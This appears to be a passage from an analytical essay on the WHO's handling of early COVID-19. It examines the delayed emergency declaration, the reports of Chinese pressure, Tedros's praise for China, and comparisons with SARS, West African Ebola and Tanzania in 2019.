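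The WHO also made an error in its daily situation reports that week. It rated the global risk as "moderate" on 23, 24 and 25 January, then changed the rating to "high" on 26 January and explained in a footnote that the earlier rating had been a mistake. A drafting slip seems more likely than a decision to play down the outbreak, because Tedros had told reporters on 23 January that the outbreak was a "very high risk" in China and also a risk regionally and globally (UN News, 2020). But the correction makes the decision not to declare a global emergency harder to defend, because it means the WHO considered the global risk high on the day it made that decision.

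### Beijing, and the declaration

The committee had offered to meet again in about ten days, or earlier if Tedros wished, and he said this could be "in a day", according to KFF. He first went to Beijing, where he and his senior staff met Xi Jinping, China's president, on 28 January. Afterwards he praised the Chinese response warmly. At a press conference after the trip, he called the evidence of human-to-human transmission outside China "most deeply disturbing", according to a news story in evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*WHO officials say coronavirus spread outside of China is of 'grave concern'* (2023)). He said the numbers abroad were still small but could lead to a much larger outbreak.

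The committee met on 30 January and this time agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC. Tedros declared one the same day. By then China had reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020), the secretariat told the committee of 83 cases in 18 other countries and human-to-human transmission in three of them. The Independent Panel gives the day's figures as 98 cases in 18 countries, with such transmission in at least four.

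The change of mind is therefore easy to explain without politics. Ryan had said on 22 January that person-to-person transmission outside China would matter, and by 30 January it had occurred. Why the committee did not meet a few days earlier, for example on 27 January, is less clear. Tedros may have wanted to see Xi before deciding, or to avoid declaring an emergency just before asking China for more access, but nobody has published evidence of either.

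### Did Xi Jinping ask for a delay?

In May 2020 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, citing Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Xi had telephoned Tedros on 21 January. Xi allegedly asked him to hold back information about human-to-human transmission and to delay a pandemic warning. According to Asia Times, the BND also estimated that China's information policy had lost the world four to six weeks.

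The WHO called the report "unfounded and untrue" and said the two men had never spoken by phone. The BND declined to comment, according to Euronews' *WHO denies report of pressure to withhold info* (2020). The public has not seen the intelligence assessment or any recording or transcript of the alleged call, so the claim rests on a magazine's account of the assessment.

The alleged request to withhold news of human-to-human transmission also makes little sense on the date given. By 20 January both the WHO's regional office and a leading Chinese doctor had spoken publicly of such transmission, so little was left to withhold, and Ryan discussed the evidence openly at the press conference on the 22nd. If Xi made this request, the WHO did not comply. The request for a delay fits events better, since the declaration came nine days after the alleged call, but the split in the committee is enough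 to explain that delay. In the BND's favour, it wasn't simply repeating American claims. According to the same *Der Spiegel* report, it doubted Washington's claim that the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory.

A few days later Newsweek published a different allegation, in *As China Hoarded Medical Supplies, the CIA Believes It Tried to Stop* (Jamali and O'Connor, 2020). Two US intelligence officials confirmed that, according to a CIA report, China had threatened to stop cooperating with the WHO's investigation if the WHO declared an emergency. The officials could not say whether Xi was involved. The report's title described the WHO as "Mindful But Not Beholden to China", which seems closer to deference than capture, although a title alone is weak evidence.

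The WHO's reply to *Newsweek* was narrower than its reply to *Der Spiegel*. A spokesman said that Tedros had not communicated with Xi on 20, 21 or 22 January, and that the possible declaration "did not come up" when they met on the 28th. The spokesman would not say whether other Chinese officials had tried to delay or change the announcement. A threat from a lower-ranking official is more plausible than a phone call from Xi, because the WHO's staff already worried about losing access to China and an official would only have needed to hint at it. If China did make the threat, Tedros still declared the emergency, and no published evidence shows that the threat delayed him.

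### What eight days of growth would mean

The Associated Press calculated from Chinese data that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. That figure covers four weeks, so it does not by itself measure the effect of waiting from 22 to 30 January.

An outbreak that grows 100-fold in 28 days doubles about 6.6 times, or once every 4.2 days. One that grows 200-fold doubles about 7.6 times, or once every 3.7 days. At those rates, the number of people infected would double between 1.9 and 2.2 times in the eight days from 22 to 30 January, growing 3.7- to 4.5-fold.

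This figure estimates how much the outbreak grew during the delay, and the harm done by the delay was almost certainly much smaller. The calculation assumes steady growth for four weeks, but the authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January, so growth in the last week may have been quite different from the average.

The data also depend on how thoroughly people were looking for cases. Chinese health workers began screening and testing across the country in mid-January, and Ryan warned on the 22nd that many newly reported cases might be patients who had fallen ill days or weeks earlier. Confirmed cases in China rose from 557 on 23 January to 7,711 on 30 January, nearly 14-fold in a week, whereas the doubling times above would give less than a fourfold rise. Much of the difference was probably China finding infections that already existed. The Associated Press used figures that Chinese researchers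 had compiled afterwards, which reduces this problem, but by then nobody could test most of the people who had been mildly ill in early January.

An emergency declaration can slow an outbreak only if it leads governments or the public to do something they would not otherwise have done. China was already taking more drastic measures than the WHO would have recommended, so the benefit of an earlier declaration would have had to come mainly from other countries. How those countries responded to the 30 January declaration suggests how large that benefit might have been.

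### The advice against travel restrictions

The declaration came with advice that many governments disliked. The committee did not recommend "any travel or trade restriction based on the current information available", and Tedros issued this as a temporary recommendation. He stressed at the press conference that the WHO opposed such restrictions on China, according to *WHO* (2020), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. States could still impose them, but under Article 43 of the IHR, a state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider. The United States and many other countries imposed restrictions within days, and President Trump later made the WHO's advice one of his main complaints.

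The WHO's position on travel and trade bans follows from the treaty's aim of protecting both activities. The usual argument for this position is that governments will hide outbreaks if reporting one gets their citizens banned and their exports blocked. Bans can also delay medical staff and supplies, and they may come too late if the virus is already spreading elsewhere.

By the committee's own count, only 7 of the 83 cases abroad were in people who had not travelled to China, so critics could argue that restricting travel from China might have cut off the main source of new outbreaks. But the Independent Panel noted that countries were at first mostly testing people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan. That approach would have missed most infections among people who had not travelled, so the count probably overstates how much of the spread came directly from China.

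The WHO's statements about Wuhan also contained a tension. On 22 January Tedros commended the closure of the city and said that strong action by China would also "minimize the chances of this outbreak spreading internationally". If stopping people from leaving Wuhan could do that, stopping some of them from entering Bangkok or Paris could presumably have helped too. The WHO could answer that China had chosen to restrict its own citizens, and that the IHR are stricter about how one country treats travellers from another. That legal distinction is fair, but which government stopped a traveller made no difference to the spread of the virus. Early restrictions could probably have given some countries more time, but this would have helped only governments that used it to prepare, and most did not.

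### The lost month

When it recommended the declaration, the committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. On 4 February Tedros told member states that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and the rest of the world had 176, in 24 countries. In its progress report, the Independent Panel described the low number of cases abroad as a clear signal that countries with only a handful needed to act quickly, but few of them did.

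The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said most governments failed to act because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less disruptive than acting against a disease whose consequences were still uncertain. The countries that moved early, some before they had a confirmed case, did much better. Several in East and South-East Asia had been through SARS and had set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak.

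Many governments also seem not to have understood that a PHEIC was the WHO's highest alarm. During February, calls grew for the WHO to use the word "pandemic", a term that the IHR neither use nor define. The WHO did so on 11 March, with 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries. The word had no legal effect, but many governments took serious action only after the WHO used it.

It is hard to know how much the word "pandemic" contributed. By mid-March many of these countries had widespread infections and hospitals filling with patients, which would have alarmed their governments whatever the WHO called the outbreak. The Panel asked in its progress report whether using the word earlier would have helped, but did not claim in its final report that it would have.

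### What could an earlier declaration have changed?

A declaration on 22 or 23 January would have added little to the WHO's advice. On the 23rd, the committee told all countries to prepare for active surveillance, early detection, isolation and contact tracing. It also advised China to screen departing passengers at airports and ports in the affected provinces, and called for an international mission to China. Tedros issued much the same advice a week later as temporary recommendations, but these were not binding either, so a declaration could not have forced China to accept the mission.

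Declaring the emergency a week earlier would have lifted the IHR's restriction on sharing confidential information sooner, so the WHO could have given other governments whatever unpublished data China had supplied. That might have helped a few of them, but the WHO's main problem was that it had too little of this data.

The rest of the benefit would have come from the alarm itself. Governments inclined to act would have had another week to buy equipment, prepare tests and train contact tracers, and in some places that could have saved many lives. But most governments did little in the 41 days between the declaration and the WHO's use of the word "pandemic", and they seem unlikely to have done much more in 49 days. An earlier declaration would also have carried some risk. Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that faster action by China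 and the WHO would obviously have saved lives, but he and other experts thought that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information at all.

A declaration in mid-January could have done more than the one on 30 January. The Lunar New Year holiday, China's busiest travel season, began on 25 January, and people were leaving Wuhan freely until the 23rd. If the WHO had known of China's confidential order of 14 January to prepare for a pandemic, the committee could have met a week earlier, with a much stronger case for declaring an emergency and in time to warn people before they travelled.

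## Was the praise for China deference, bargaining or honest opinion?

The day after he met Xi, Tedros told reporters in Geneva that China was "completely committed to transparency, both internally and externally". He also said that Xi's detailed knowledge of the outbreak had impressed him, as Kelland and Nebehay reported in *Special Report* (2020), a Reuters investigation. He declared the emergency a day later, on 30 January. In that speech, *World Health Organization International Public Health Emergency Declaration for Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, 2020), he called the speed with which China sequenced the virus and shared the genome "beyond words". He said that China was "setting a new standard for outbreak response" and that he had left Beijing "in absolutely no doubt" about its commitment to transparency. He said twice that the declaration was "not a vote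 of no confidence in China".

Tedros continued to praise China in February. On the 3rd he praised Xi's "personal leadership" to the WHO's Executive Board and said that the spread outside China could be "controlled easily", thanks in part to China's efforts, according to *WHO Chief Said Coronavirus Could Be ‘Controlled Easily’* (Kerr, 2020), an article on a conservative US news site. At a briefing on the 12th, a reporter asked whether the Chinese government had requested the praise to save face. Tedros replied that almost all the member states at the recent board meeting had praised China too, according to *WHO chief defends praise for response* (Chen, 2020), in the state newspaper China Daily. Lau's *Coronavirus*, a South China Morning Post report, quotes him as saying at the same briefing, "We don't say anything to please anyone." He also confirmed that China still had not approved the make-up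 of an advance team that the WHO wanted to send.

The WHO's leaders weren't alone in praising China. The Emergency Committee welcomed China's "commitment to transparency" in its statement of 30 January, though its chair had complained a week earlier about imprecise Chinese information. Trump also praised China and Xi repeatedly at first.

An expert could honestly admire how fast Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus, or how thoroughly the authorities were containing it. The WHO's praise for China's openness is harder to defend, because its staff spent much of January complaining to each other that they could not get data.

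### The Joint Mission

The longest piece of praise came from a mission the WHO had worked hard to arrange. During Tedros's visit on 28 January, China agreed to accept an international team, which began work 19 days later, on 16 February. In between, the two sides spent more than a week negotiating who would go and what they would do, according to Bloomberg's *The Health of 7.8 Billion People Is Stuck in a Dangerous Place*. Bernhard Schwartlander, Tedros's chief of staff, said the WHO typically has to convince a country that it is coming "to help, not to police you".

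The mission had 25 members, 12 of them Chinese. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO adviser, led it with Liang Wannian of China's National Health Commission. The foreign members met on the first day to discuss their terms of reference. A little over a week earlier, Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom local officials had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the virus, had died of it, causing an outcry in China. But the team's brief did not include examining whether officials had suppressed early warnings. "It was not going to be helpful," said Dale Fisher, an infectious-disease specialist from Singapore on the team. He told Bloomberg that the members wanted to collect technical information and look forward.

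The mission did not investigate where the virus came from, either. Kelland and Nebehay described the January agreement as covering the origins of the outbreak. But the four objectives in the mission's report (WHO, 2020), published at the end of February, concern the spread of the disease, measures against it, recommendations and future research. The members noted that nobody had identified an animal source and that Chinese teams were working on it. In *SARS-CoV-2* (2022), a review of how a forensic investigation might be organized, Himmel and Frey point out that no independent team carried one out.

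Only a few of the mission's members got permission to visit Wuhan, on 22 and 23 February. *The China-WHO joint expert mission on COVID-19 visits Wuhan* (2020), from China's National Health Commission, lists their stops as a hospital, a temporary hospital in a sports centre and the provincial disease control centre, but not the seafood market. The mission relied on government reports, interviews and visits elsewhere in China for the rest of its evidence. It produced its charts "with the agreement of the relevant groups", which presumably gave Chinese institutions some say over what it could publish.

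In the report, the mission called China's response "perhaps the most ambitious, agile and aggressive disease containment effort in history" and credited Xi with having "personally directed" it. It also urged other countries to keep reassessing any travel and trade restrictions on China that went beyond the Emergency Committee's advice, something Beijing badly wanted. The criticism came in a single sentence listing "areas for improvement", including acting at once on early alerts and communicating key data more clearly to other countries. The mission wrote that China had shared the genome with the WHO on 10 January but did not mention that state laboratories had been holding full sequences for days.

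U.S. Right to Know's *Emails raise questions about China’s sway over first WHO mission on COVID-19* describes partly redacted messages about the drafting. The group, which campaigns for an investigation of risky virus research, obtained them from the US government. In one message, Aylward told colleagues that he and Liang had agreed on an addition that would "meet China's need for a strong assessment of its response". Other international members advised him to "dial it back a bit" and at least hint at shortcomings. Aylward also refused to sign anything containing the name SARS-CoV-2, citing China's "deep history" with SARS. Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar, told the group it seemed "quite clear" that China had exerted some influence over the mission.

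That seems right, though the emails are weaker evidence than the group suggests. A "strong assessment" could mean a thorough one rather than a flattering one, and the censors blacked out what Aylward proposed to add. He also wrote that the international members' opinions mattered most, and the published sentence on areas for improvement is more or less the hint they had asked for. But an independent assessor would not normally start from what the government being assessed needs.

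### What each explanation would predict

Four explanations of the praise are in circulation, and more than one of them could be true at once.

| Explanation | Who holds it | What one would expect to find if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion: the WHO knowingly helped China to hide the danger | The US government | Staff who knew more than they told the public, and public statements that followed Beijing's line |
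| Flattery to obtain data | The Associated Press, from its reading of the recordings | Complaints in private, and the warmest praise when the WHO wanted something |
| Sincere admiration for Chinese science and containment | Tedros and Ryan | Private opinions that match the public ones |
| Lack of legal power | The WHO's defenders | The same gentle treatment for any state that withholds data |

### Collusion

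Trump accused the WHO of colluding with China to conceal the extent of the crisis. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since repeated the charge as US health secretary. In a speech reported by Health Policy Watch, he said the WHO had suppressed reports of human-to-human transmission "under pressure from China" and then helped China promote a fiction about the origin of the virus.

The first part of Kennedy's charge does not fit the recordings, in which WHO staff lacked the data they would have needed to hide. According to the Associated Press, staff also debated how to press China for gene sequences and case details without angering the authorities or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Colluding officials would have had no reason to debate this, and they would not have announced human-to-human transmission before Beijing did.

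In the recordings, Ryan told colleagues that the WHO could best "protect China" from possible action by other countries by getting the data and determining for itself whether the virus spread easily between people. That proposal is close to the opposite of a cover-up, although the words "protect China" might seem to support the charge.

The Joint Mission stated flatly that "COVID-19 is a zoonotic virus", meaning one that comes from animals, before anyone had found the animal. That was premature, but collusion isn't needed to explain it, because several scientific papers that Himmel and Frey cite reached the same conclusion.

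The recordings don't rule out a private understanding between Tedros and Beijing, because he would have been unlikely to mention one at a staff meeting. The German and American intelligence claims about Chinese pressure concern private contacts of this kind. But nobody has published evidence that such an understanding existed or changed anything the WHO did.

### Sincere admiration

Tedros and his colleagues had good reasons to admire parts of the Chinese response. Ryan told Kelland and Nebehay that he and Tedros had found China's containment plans solid and thought it important to support them. In the recordings, WHO experts praised the Chinese scientists when they had no audience to please. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who as Director-General had criticized China over SARS, told Bloomberg that this time there had been no "weeks of central cover-up in Beijing", although the local authorities had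 taken too long. Her earlier criticism of China makes her opinion more credible, but she gave it before the Associated Press reported on the central government's gag order.

The Joint Mission also had evidence that containment was working. China reported 2,478 new cases on the first day of the advance team's work and 409 on the mission's last day, two weeks later. A government can manipulate case counts, so the members looked for other signs. At one major Wuhan hospital, the number of patients at the fever clinic had fallen from 500 a day to about 50. Beds were emptying, and researchers were struggling to find new patients for drug trials. All of that would be difficult to fake, and the mission was right to conclude that the decline was real.

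Tedros also praised many other governments, including those of South Korea, Italy, Iran and Japan, and he once publicly complimented Ivanka Trump on an article. Some of what sounded like special treatment for China may just be his usual way of speaking.

Sincerity explains much less of the praise for China's transparency. While Tedros was in Beijing, his staff still had a list of information they wanted from China. Tom Grein of the acute events team told an internal meeting, "It could all happen and the floodgates open, or there's no communication." Two days later, Tedros said he had "absolutely no doubt" about China's transparency.

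Tedros himself soon became less certain. John Mackenzie, a member of the Emergency Committee, told the *Financial Times* that Chinese officials had tried to hide cases early on. When a reporter raised this on 5 February, Tedros answered, "I cannot say they hid or they didn't" (Ravelo, 2020, *Tedros addresses criticism against China coronavirus response*). He argued that hidden cases would have crossed borders anyway, and that there were few cases abroad. This argument is weak because officials could have concealed cases in early January even if there were few abroad in February.

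A more charitable reading is that Tedros may have believed Xi's promises. On 20 January Xi had publicly called for timely information and more international cooperation, and Tedros mostly praised China's *commitment* to transparency. But in the same speech Tedros also praised how quickly China had shared the genome, which his emergencies chief had spent part of January waiting for.

### Lack of legal power

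The WHO's defenders start from the fact that it cannot compel a state, which left Tedros with little besides "politicking and cajoling", as Kelland and Nebehay put it. In the recordings, Ryan similarly complained that the WHO could do little as long as China supplied the minimum the law required.

This explains why the WHO needed China's cooperation, but not why Tedros chose praise to get it. Brundtland criticized China in 2003 under older and weaker rules, and in September 2019 the WHO publicly rebuked Tanzania over a suspected Ebola outbreak. Ryan brought up the Tanzanian case and told colleagues, "We have to be consistent." The agency had the same legal powers over Tanzania as over China, so those powers alone can't explain the difference in tone.

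### Flattery to obtain data

The best evidence for deliberate flattery comes from people close to Tedros. After the Beijing trip, several advisers worried about how his effusive language would look and suggested he tone it down, according to one person familiar with the discussions. Tedros refused, partly because he wanted to keep China's cooperation. Both this person and a WHO official told Kelland and Nebehay he knew he might upset China's rivals but thought losing Beijing's help would be worse. "That's the calculation you make," the first source said. The sources are anonymous and may have wanted to make Tedros look shrewd, but their account agrees with the recordings. The Associated Press reporters, who had heard the recordings, also thought the WHO was praising China to coax out more information.

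The timing also fits bargaining. The praise was warmest around 28 January, when Tedros was asking Xi for data and access, and it continued on 12 February, when the team was waiting for approval. Tedros's denial that day is weak evidence either way, because a Director-General who was flattering a government for tactical reasons could not admit it without spoiling the effect.

Ryan was more open about his reasons for holding back. On 13 February Larry Kudlow, Trump's economic adviser, complained of a "lack of transparency" from China, and Ryan defended China the next day. When a reporter asked whether the Chinese authorities had made mistakes, he said it was not the time for "public recrimination", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO defends China after US criticism over outbreak* (2020). "The last thing you tell someone that needs to get a job done", he added, is that they failed last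 week. He thought that discussing mistakes would harm the containment effort as well as the flow of data, but he didn't claim that China had made none.

If the praise was bargaining, the WHO did not bargain very well. The emails about the Joint Mission suggest that China wanted a favorable assessment, which the WHO could have traded. But Tedros gave away most of that praise at the end of January, more than two weeks before the team arrived.

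### When praise is the better choice

The argument for flattery is easier to judge when stated formally. Suppose a Director-General can either praise a government or criticize it. Let *D* be the value of the data the government holds, *q*₀ the chance of getting the data after praise, and *q*₁ the chance after criticism. Criticism also warns other states that the official information is incomplete. Let *W* be the value of that warning.

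Praise is then worth *q*₀ × *D* on average, and criticism is worth *q*₁ × *D* + *W*. Praise is the better choice only if

(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *D* > *W*.

In words, the extra data that praise can be expected to bring must be worth more than the warning the agency gives up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q*₀ = 0.6, *q*₁ = 0.3 and *D* = 10. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. Praise is the better choice if *W* is 2 (6 against 5), but not if *W* is 4 (6 against 7). So two people who agree about how China would react could still disagree about the praise if they value the warning differently.

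Nobody knows the real values of *q*₀ and *q*₁, but there is some evidence that the gap between them was large. Michel Yao, who ran emergency operations for the WHO in Africa, told Kelland and Nebehay that several countries had shut off access after the WHO announced cholera outbreaks there. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that China could have thrown the WHO out if it had pushed too hard. Ali Mokdad feared that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information.

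But on 4 February Tedros mildly criticized other countries in public, and it seems to have worked. He told member states that the WHO had complete reports for only 38% of the cases outside China, and that some rich countries were well behind. "I don't think it's because they lack capacity," he said. A day later he reported that some of them had begun to send data, according to Ravelo. This is limited evidence, because he named no country and these governments had less to be embarrassed about than China did, but it shows that public criticism does not always make governments less cooperative.

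The gap also depends on how much the agency is already getting. Brundtland told Kelland and Nebehay that she had spoken out in 2003 because China wasn't giving the WHO access. She had little to lose, and the WHO may not have had much to lose in early January 2020 either, when its requests for specifics were getting nowhere. If *q*₀ is only 0.1, the gap cannot be larger than 0.1, and in the invented example any warning worth more than 1 is better than praise. The case for flattery was probably weaker in early January than at the end of the month, when Xi had promised cooperation and China had something specific to offer.

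### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the option of saying nothing. The WHO could have pressed China in private and thanked it for what it had sent, without vouching for its transparency. Schwartlander said discussions behind closed doors were sometimes "very tough", but such private pressure is as compatible with public silence as with public praise. J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Bloomberg that the WHO had been "uncritically passing along" Chinese information when "a little more distance" would have been better.

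Suppose, in the earlier example with invented numbers, that silence gives a 0.55 chance of getting the data. Silence is then worth 5.5 and praise 6, so praise is still better, but only by half a point.

That half-point advantage over silence has to outweigh the harm that praise does to third parties. When the WHO says nothing about the quality of Chinese data, other governments know they have no assessment from it, but if it says China's transparency is beyond doubt, they may trust the case counts and plan around them. Suppose this misleading effect takes 1 point off the value of praise. Praise is then worth 5, the same as criticism when *W* is 2, and silence is worth more than either, at 5.5.

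The formula also treats praise and warning as alternatives, but on 30 January Tedros declared a global emergency and praised China in the same speech. By then he was open about the danger of the virus, but he did not tell other governments that the WHO was still short of Chinese data. For late January, *W* should therefore count only the value of telling them about that shortage.

An agency that has vouched for one government will also find it harder to be believed about the next, and its critics will use the praise against it. By March 2020 the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a US think tank, was writing that Tedros's "lavish praise" had sharpened questions about Chinese influence in the UN. Japan's deputy prime minister, Taro Aso, said people had started calling the WHO the "Chinese Health Organization", according to ThePrint's *WHO’s initial praise for China on Covid response turns to concern*.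 A European envoy told Kelland and Nebehay that there was "always a grinding of teeth" when Tedros praised China at his weekly briefings for diplomats.

Kamradt-Scott, who took the risk of expulsion seriously, nevertheless thought that the evidence was "clear" that Tedros had gone too far. The praise had "definitely damaged WHO's credibility", he said, and called it "perhaps a cautionary tale". If one puts the future cost of lost credibility at another 1, praise falls to 4 in the invented example and loses to criticism even when *W* is only 2. With the harm to third parties as *M* and the loss of credibility as *C*, the condition becomes

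(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *D* > *W* + *M* + *C*.

The WHO disputed that it had flattered China. It told Kelland and Nebehay that it had expressed appreciation to China "because they cooperated on issues we had sought support on", such as isolating the virus and sharing its genetic sequence. It told the Associated Press that its staff had worked to share information with all member states equally. The WHO did not explain in either reply why Tedros had called China's information sharing fast.

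### What did the praise obtain, and when?

The praise did little to secure the release of the genome or the WHO's first visit to Wuhan. China released the genome only after Zhang's team had published it, and the visit took place before Tedros's warmest remarks.

The clearest gain from Tedros's trip was China's agreement to the Joint Mission. China was also sharing some data. Ryan said on 5 February that it was sending daily case numbers and detailed epidemiological and clinical descriptions, but was struggling to keep up with individual case reports as the numbers rose.

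The mission's report of 28 February came 58 days after WHO's first formal request for information and contained much of what its staff had been asking for in January. It had epidemic curves based on when patients fell ill, and breakdowns by age, sex and place. Of 55,924 laboratory-confirmed patients, about 80% had mild or moderate disease, 13.8% were severely ill and 6.1% were critical. Among patients over 80, 21.9% had died. The mission also estimated that each patient infected 2 to 2.5 others without control measures.

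A health ministry that still had time to prepare could use these figures to work out how many hospital beds it would need, but they would have been far more useful a month earlier. Some of the report also did not hold up. The mission thought that infection without symptoms was rare and did little to spread the virus, whereas Himmel and Frey describe such carriers as able to start new chains of infection.

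Praising China got the WHO very little data on the origins of the outbreak. Tedros was still publicly asking China for it in December 2022, almost three years later.

No one can say how much of the February data China would have supplied anyway. Xi had called for more openness on 20 January, a week before Tedros arrived. By then China's leaders had their own reasons to cooperate, since they could no longer hide the epidemic and wanted other countries to lift their travel restrictions. Marie-Paule Kieny, a former WHO official, told Bloomberg that the Chinese government had "messed up in the early weeks" but had since "shared enormously". Tedros's praise may have helped bring about that change, or the government may have already decided to share more.

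### Which explanations survive?

The evidence nearly rules out collusion by the secretariat, whose staff did not have the information they supposedly hid and kept asking for it. The WHO's lack of legal power must be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the law left Tedros free to say less. Sincere admiration is enough to explain his praise for Chinese scientists and, from February, for China's containment measures, but not his certainty that China was being transparent.

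Tedros's praise for China's openness was probably deference. WHO staff knew that China was withholding data, but Tedros told the world that he had no doubts about its openness. Two people who knew his thinking said he wanted to keep Beijing's cooperation. The same facts also fit a bargain, but people who defend the praise on that ground are disputing only whether he was wrong to defer to China.

Nobody outside Tedros's circle can tell how much of his praise for China was tactical and how much was sincere. He came home from Beijing impressed by his hosts and also wanted something from them, and either would have led him to give much the same speeches. His later criticism of China does not settle the question. Gostin told the South China Morning Post (2021) that in July 2021 Tedros criticized Beijing more openly than any Director-General had criticized a member state since Brundtland. Gostin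 attributed this to lost patience with China, pressure from the West and the coming election for Director-General. If that is right, Tedros's public tone depended partly on what he needed from governments, and in January 2020 he needed China's government most.

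## Does the WHO treat powerful states more gently than weak ones?

In September 2019 the WHO publicly rebuked Tanzania for withholding information. Four months later it praised China while its staff complained in private that China was withholding information. If the WHO defers to states because they are powerful, it should usually criticize poor countries harshly and strong countries gently, and raise alarms faster when no great power is involved. The Tanzanian case fits that theory well, but SARS in 2003 and Ebola in West Africa in 2014 fit it badly.

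### SARS in 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, a province in southern China, on 16 November 2002. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, a case study, reports that the provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak only on 8 February 2003, and that China obstructed the entry of WHO teams early that year. A team led by John Mackenzie, who later sat on the Emergency Committee for COVID-19, reached Guangdong on 3 April. The WHO recorded at the time that the team then had full access to every site it asked for.

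On 7 April 2003, four days after China let a WHO team into Guangdong, Brundtland, then Director-General, told reporters in New Delhi, "It should have happened earlier, in my opinion," according to VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003). She added that there was now "good collaboration". Her criticism was milder than one might expect from the contrast people draw between her and Tedros. She later said she had spoken out because China was refusing access, but when she spoke in New Delhi, China was no longer refusing access to Guangdong.

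The WHO's staff in Beijing took a bigger risk the following week. They had visited two military hospitals and seen SARS patients there, but Chinese officials told them not to release details, PBS NewsHour (2003) reported. On 16 April Alan Schnur, who ran communicable disease control in the WHO's Beijing office, told reporters anyway that the city probably had 100 to 200 cases, compared with the health ministry's figure of 37. His colleagues said they had found unreported cases in the military hospitals, according to VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003).

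Four days later Chinese officials raised Beijing's case count to 339, and the next day they added another 109. The Communist Party removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor from their party posts, according to *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The WHO deserves only part of the credit, because a senior Chinese military surgeon had said publicly a week before Schnur that the capital had several times as many cases as the government admitted. But Schnur's estimate made the official figure much harder to defend.

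Brundtland also used travel warnings, which Tedros rejected in 2020. In April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so she had even less legal authority over SARS than Tedros had over COVID-19. She also recalled sending experts to Taiwan despite China's opposition, according to Focus Taiwan.

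Canada got gentler treatment in one respect. On 29 April, after talks with Canadian officials, Brundtland announced that the WHO was lifting its advice against travel to Toronto, PBS NewsHour reported, while the warnings for the Chinese regions stayed. New infections in Toronto had fallen, which gave the WHO a medical reason, but Canada had also lobbied hard, so the decision could look like a favour to a rich Western government. About a week later, Brundtland said the epidemic was declining in Canada but had not yet peaked in China, according to The Irish Times' *New WHO warning as SARS death toll reaches 214 in China*. But Toronto had a second wave before the end of May, so the WHO may have lifted the warning too early.

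During SARS, therefore, the WHO publicly contradicted a major power and kept its access. The episode is weaker evidence about 2020 than critics of Tedros sometimes assume, partly because China was less powerful then. It produced about 4% of the world's output in 2003 and about 16% in 2019. Brundtland had also announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term, so she did not need any government's vote.

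### Ebola in West Africa in 2014

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the poorest countries in the world when Ebola spread through them. None could have threatened the WHO's budget or the Director-General's career. If the WHO treats states gently because they are powerful, we would expect it to have raised the alarm quickly about Ebola.

The WHO was much slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014 than over COVID-19 in 2020. It announced the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and Margaret Chan, Tedros's predecessor as Director-General, declared a PHEIC about four and a half months later, on 8 August. For COVID-19 the equivalent delay was 30 days. By August 2014 nearly a thousand people had died. Later reviews were unanimously critical, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, and some suggested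 that better preparation and a faster, coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

Several things other than power slowed the WHO. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and had mostly died out in rural areas, so many experts expected this one to do the same. The WHO had cut its spending on outbreaks after the financial crisis. Chan had also been through the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when critics accused the WHO of causing unnecessary fear by declaring an emergency, and several member states ignored its recommendations.

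But the WHO also showed some deference. Internal emails made public in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed a declaration in June 2014 and worried that it might anger the African governments, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. These governments had little influence in Geneva, but WHO staff needed their cooperation to work in their countries. A poor state can therefore have some of the leverage China had in January 2020, since any government can make it difficult for foreign experts to work on its territory.

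### The rebuke of Tanzania

On 10 September 2019 the WHO picked up unofficial reports that someone with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, and it asked the government the same day to verify them. On 11 September it heard, again unofficially, that a national laboratory had found Ebola in the patient's sample. The next day it announced that it was sending a team to investigate "a rumour of unknown illness" (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *WHO deploys technical team to Tanzania to support investigation of a rumour*, 2019).

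Tanzania reported on 14 September that it had no Ebola. Two suspected patients had tested negative, but the government did not say what had made them ill. Two days later the WHO learned that Tanzania was not considering sending samples to an outside laboratory for confirmation. On 19 September it heard that someone who had been in contact with the first patient was sick in hospital, and it sent another verification request. Tanzania replied the same day that it had no confirmed or suspected Ebola cases.

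On 21 September the WHO published a day-by-day account of this correspondence, which Avian Flu Diary's *WHO DON : Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019) reproduced. The WHO complained that Tanzania had not supplied clinical data, the results of its investigations, information about contacts or any tests for other diseases. It said it could not form a hypothesis about the cause without them. It rated the risk as very high for Tanzania, high for the region and low for the world.

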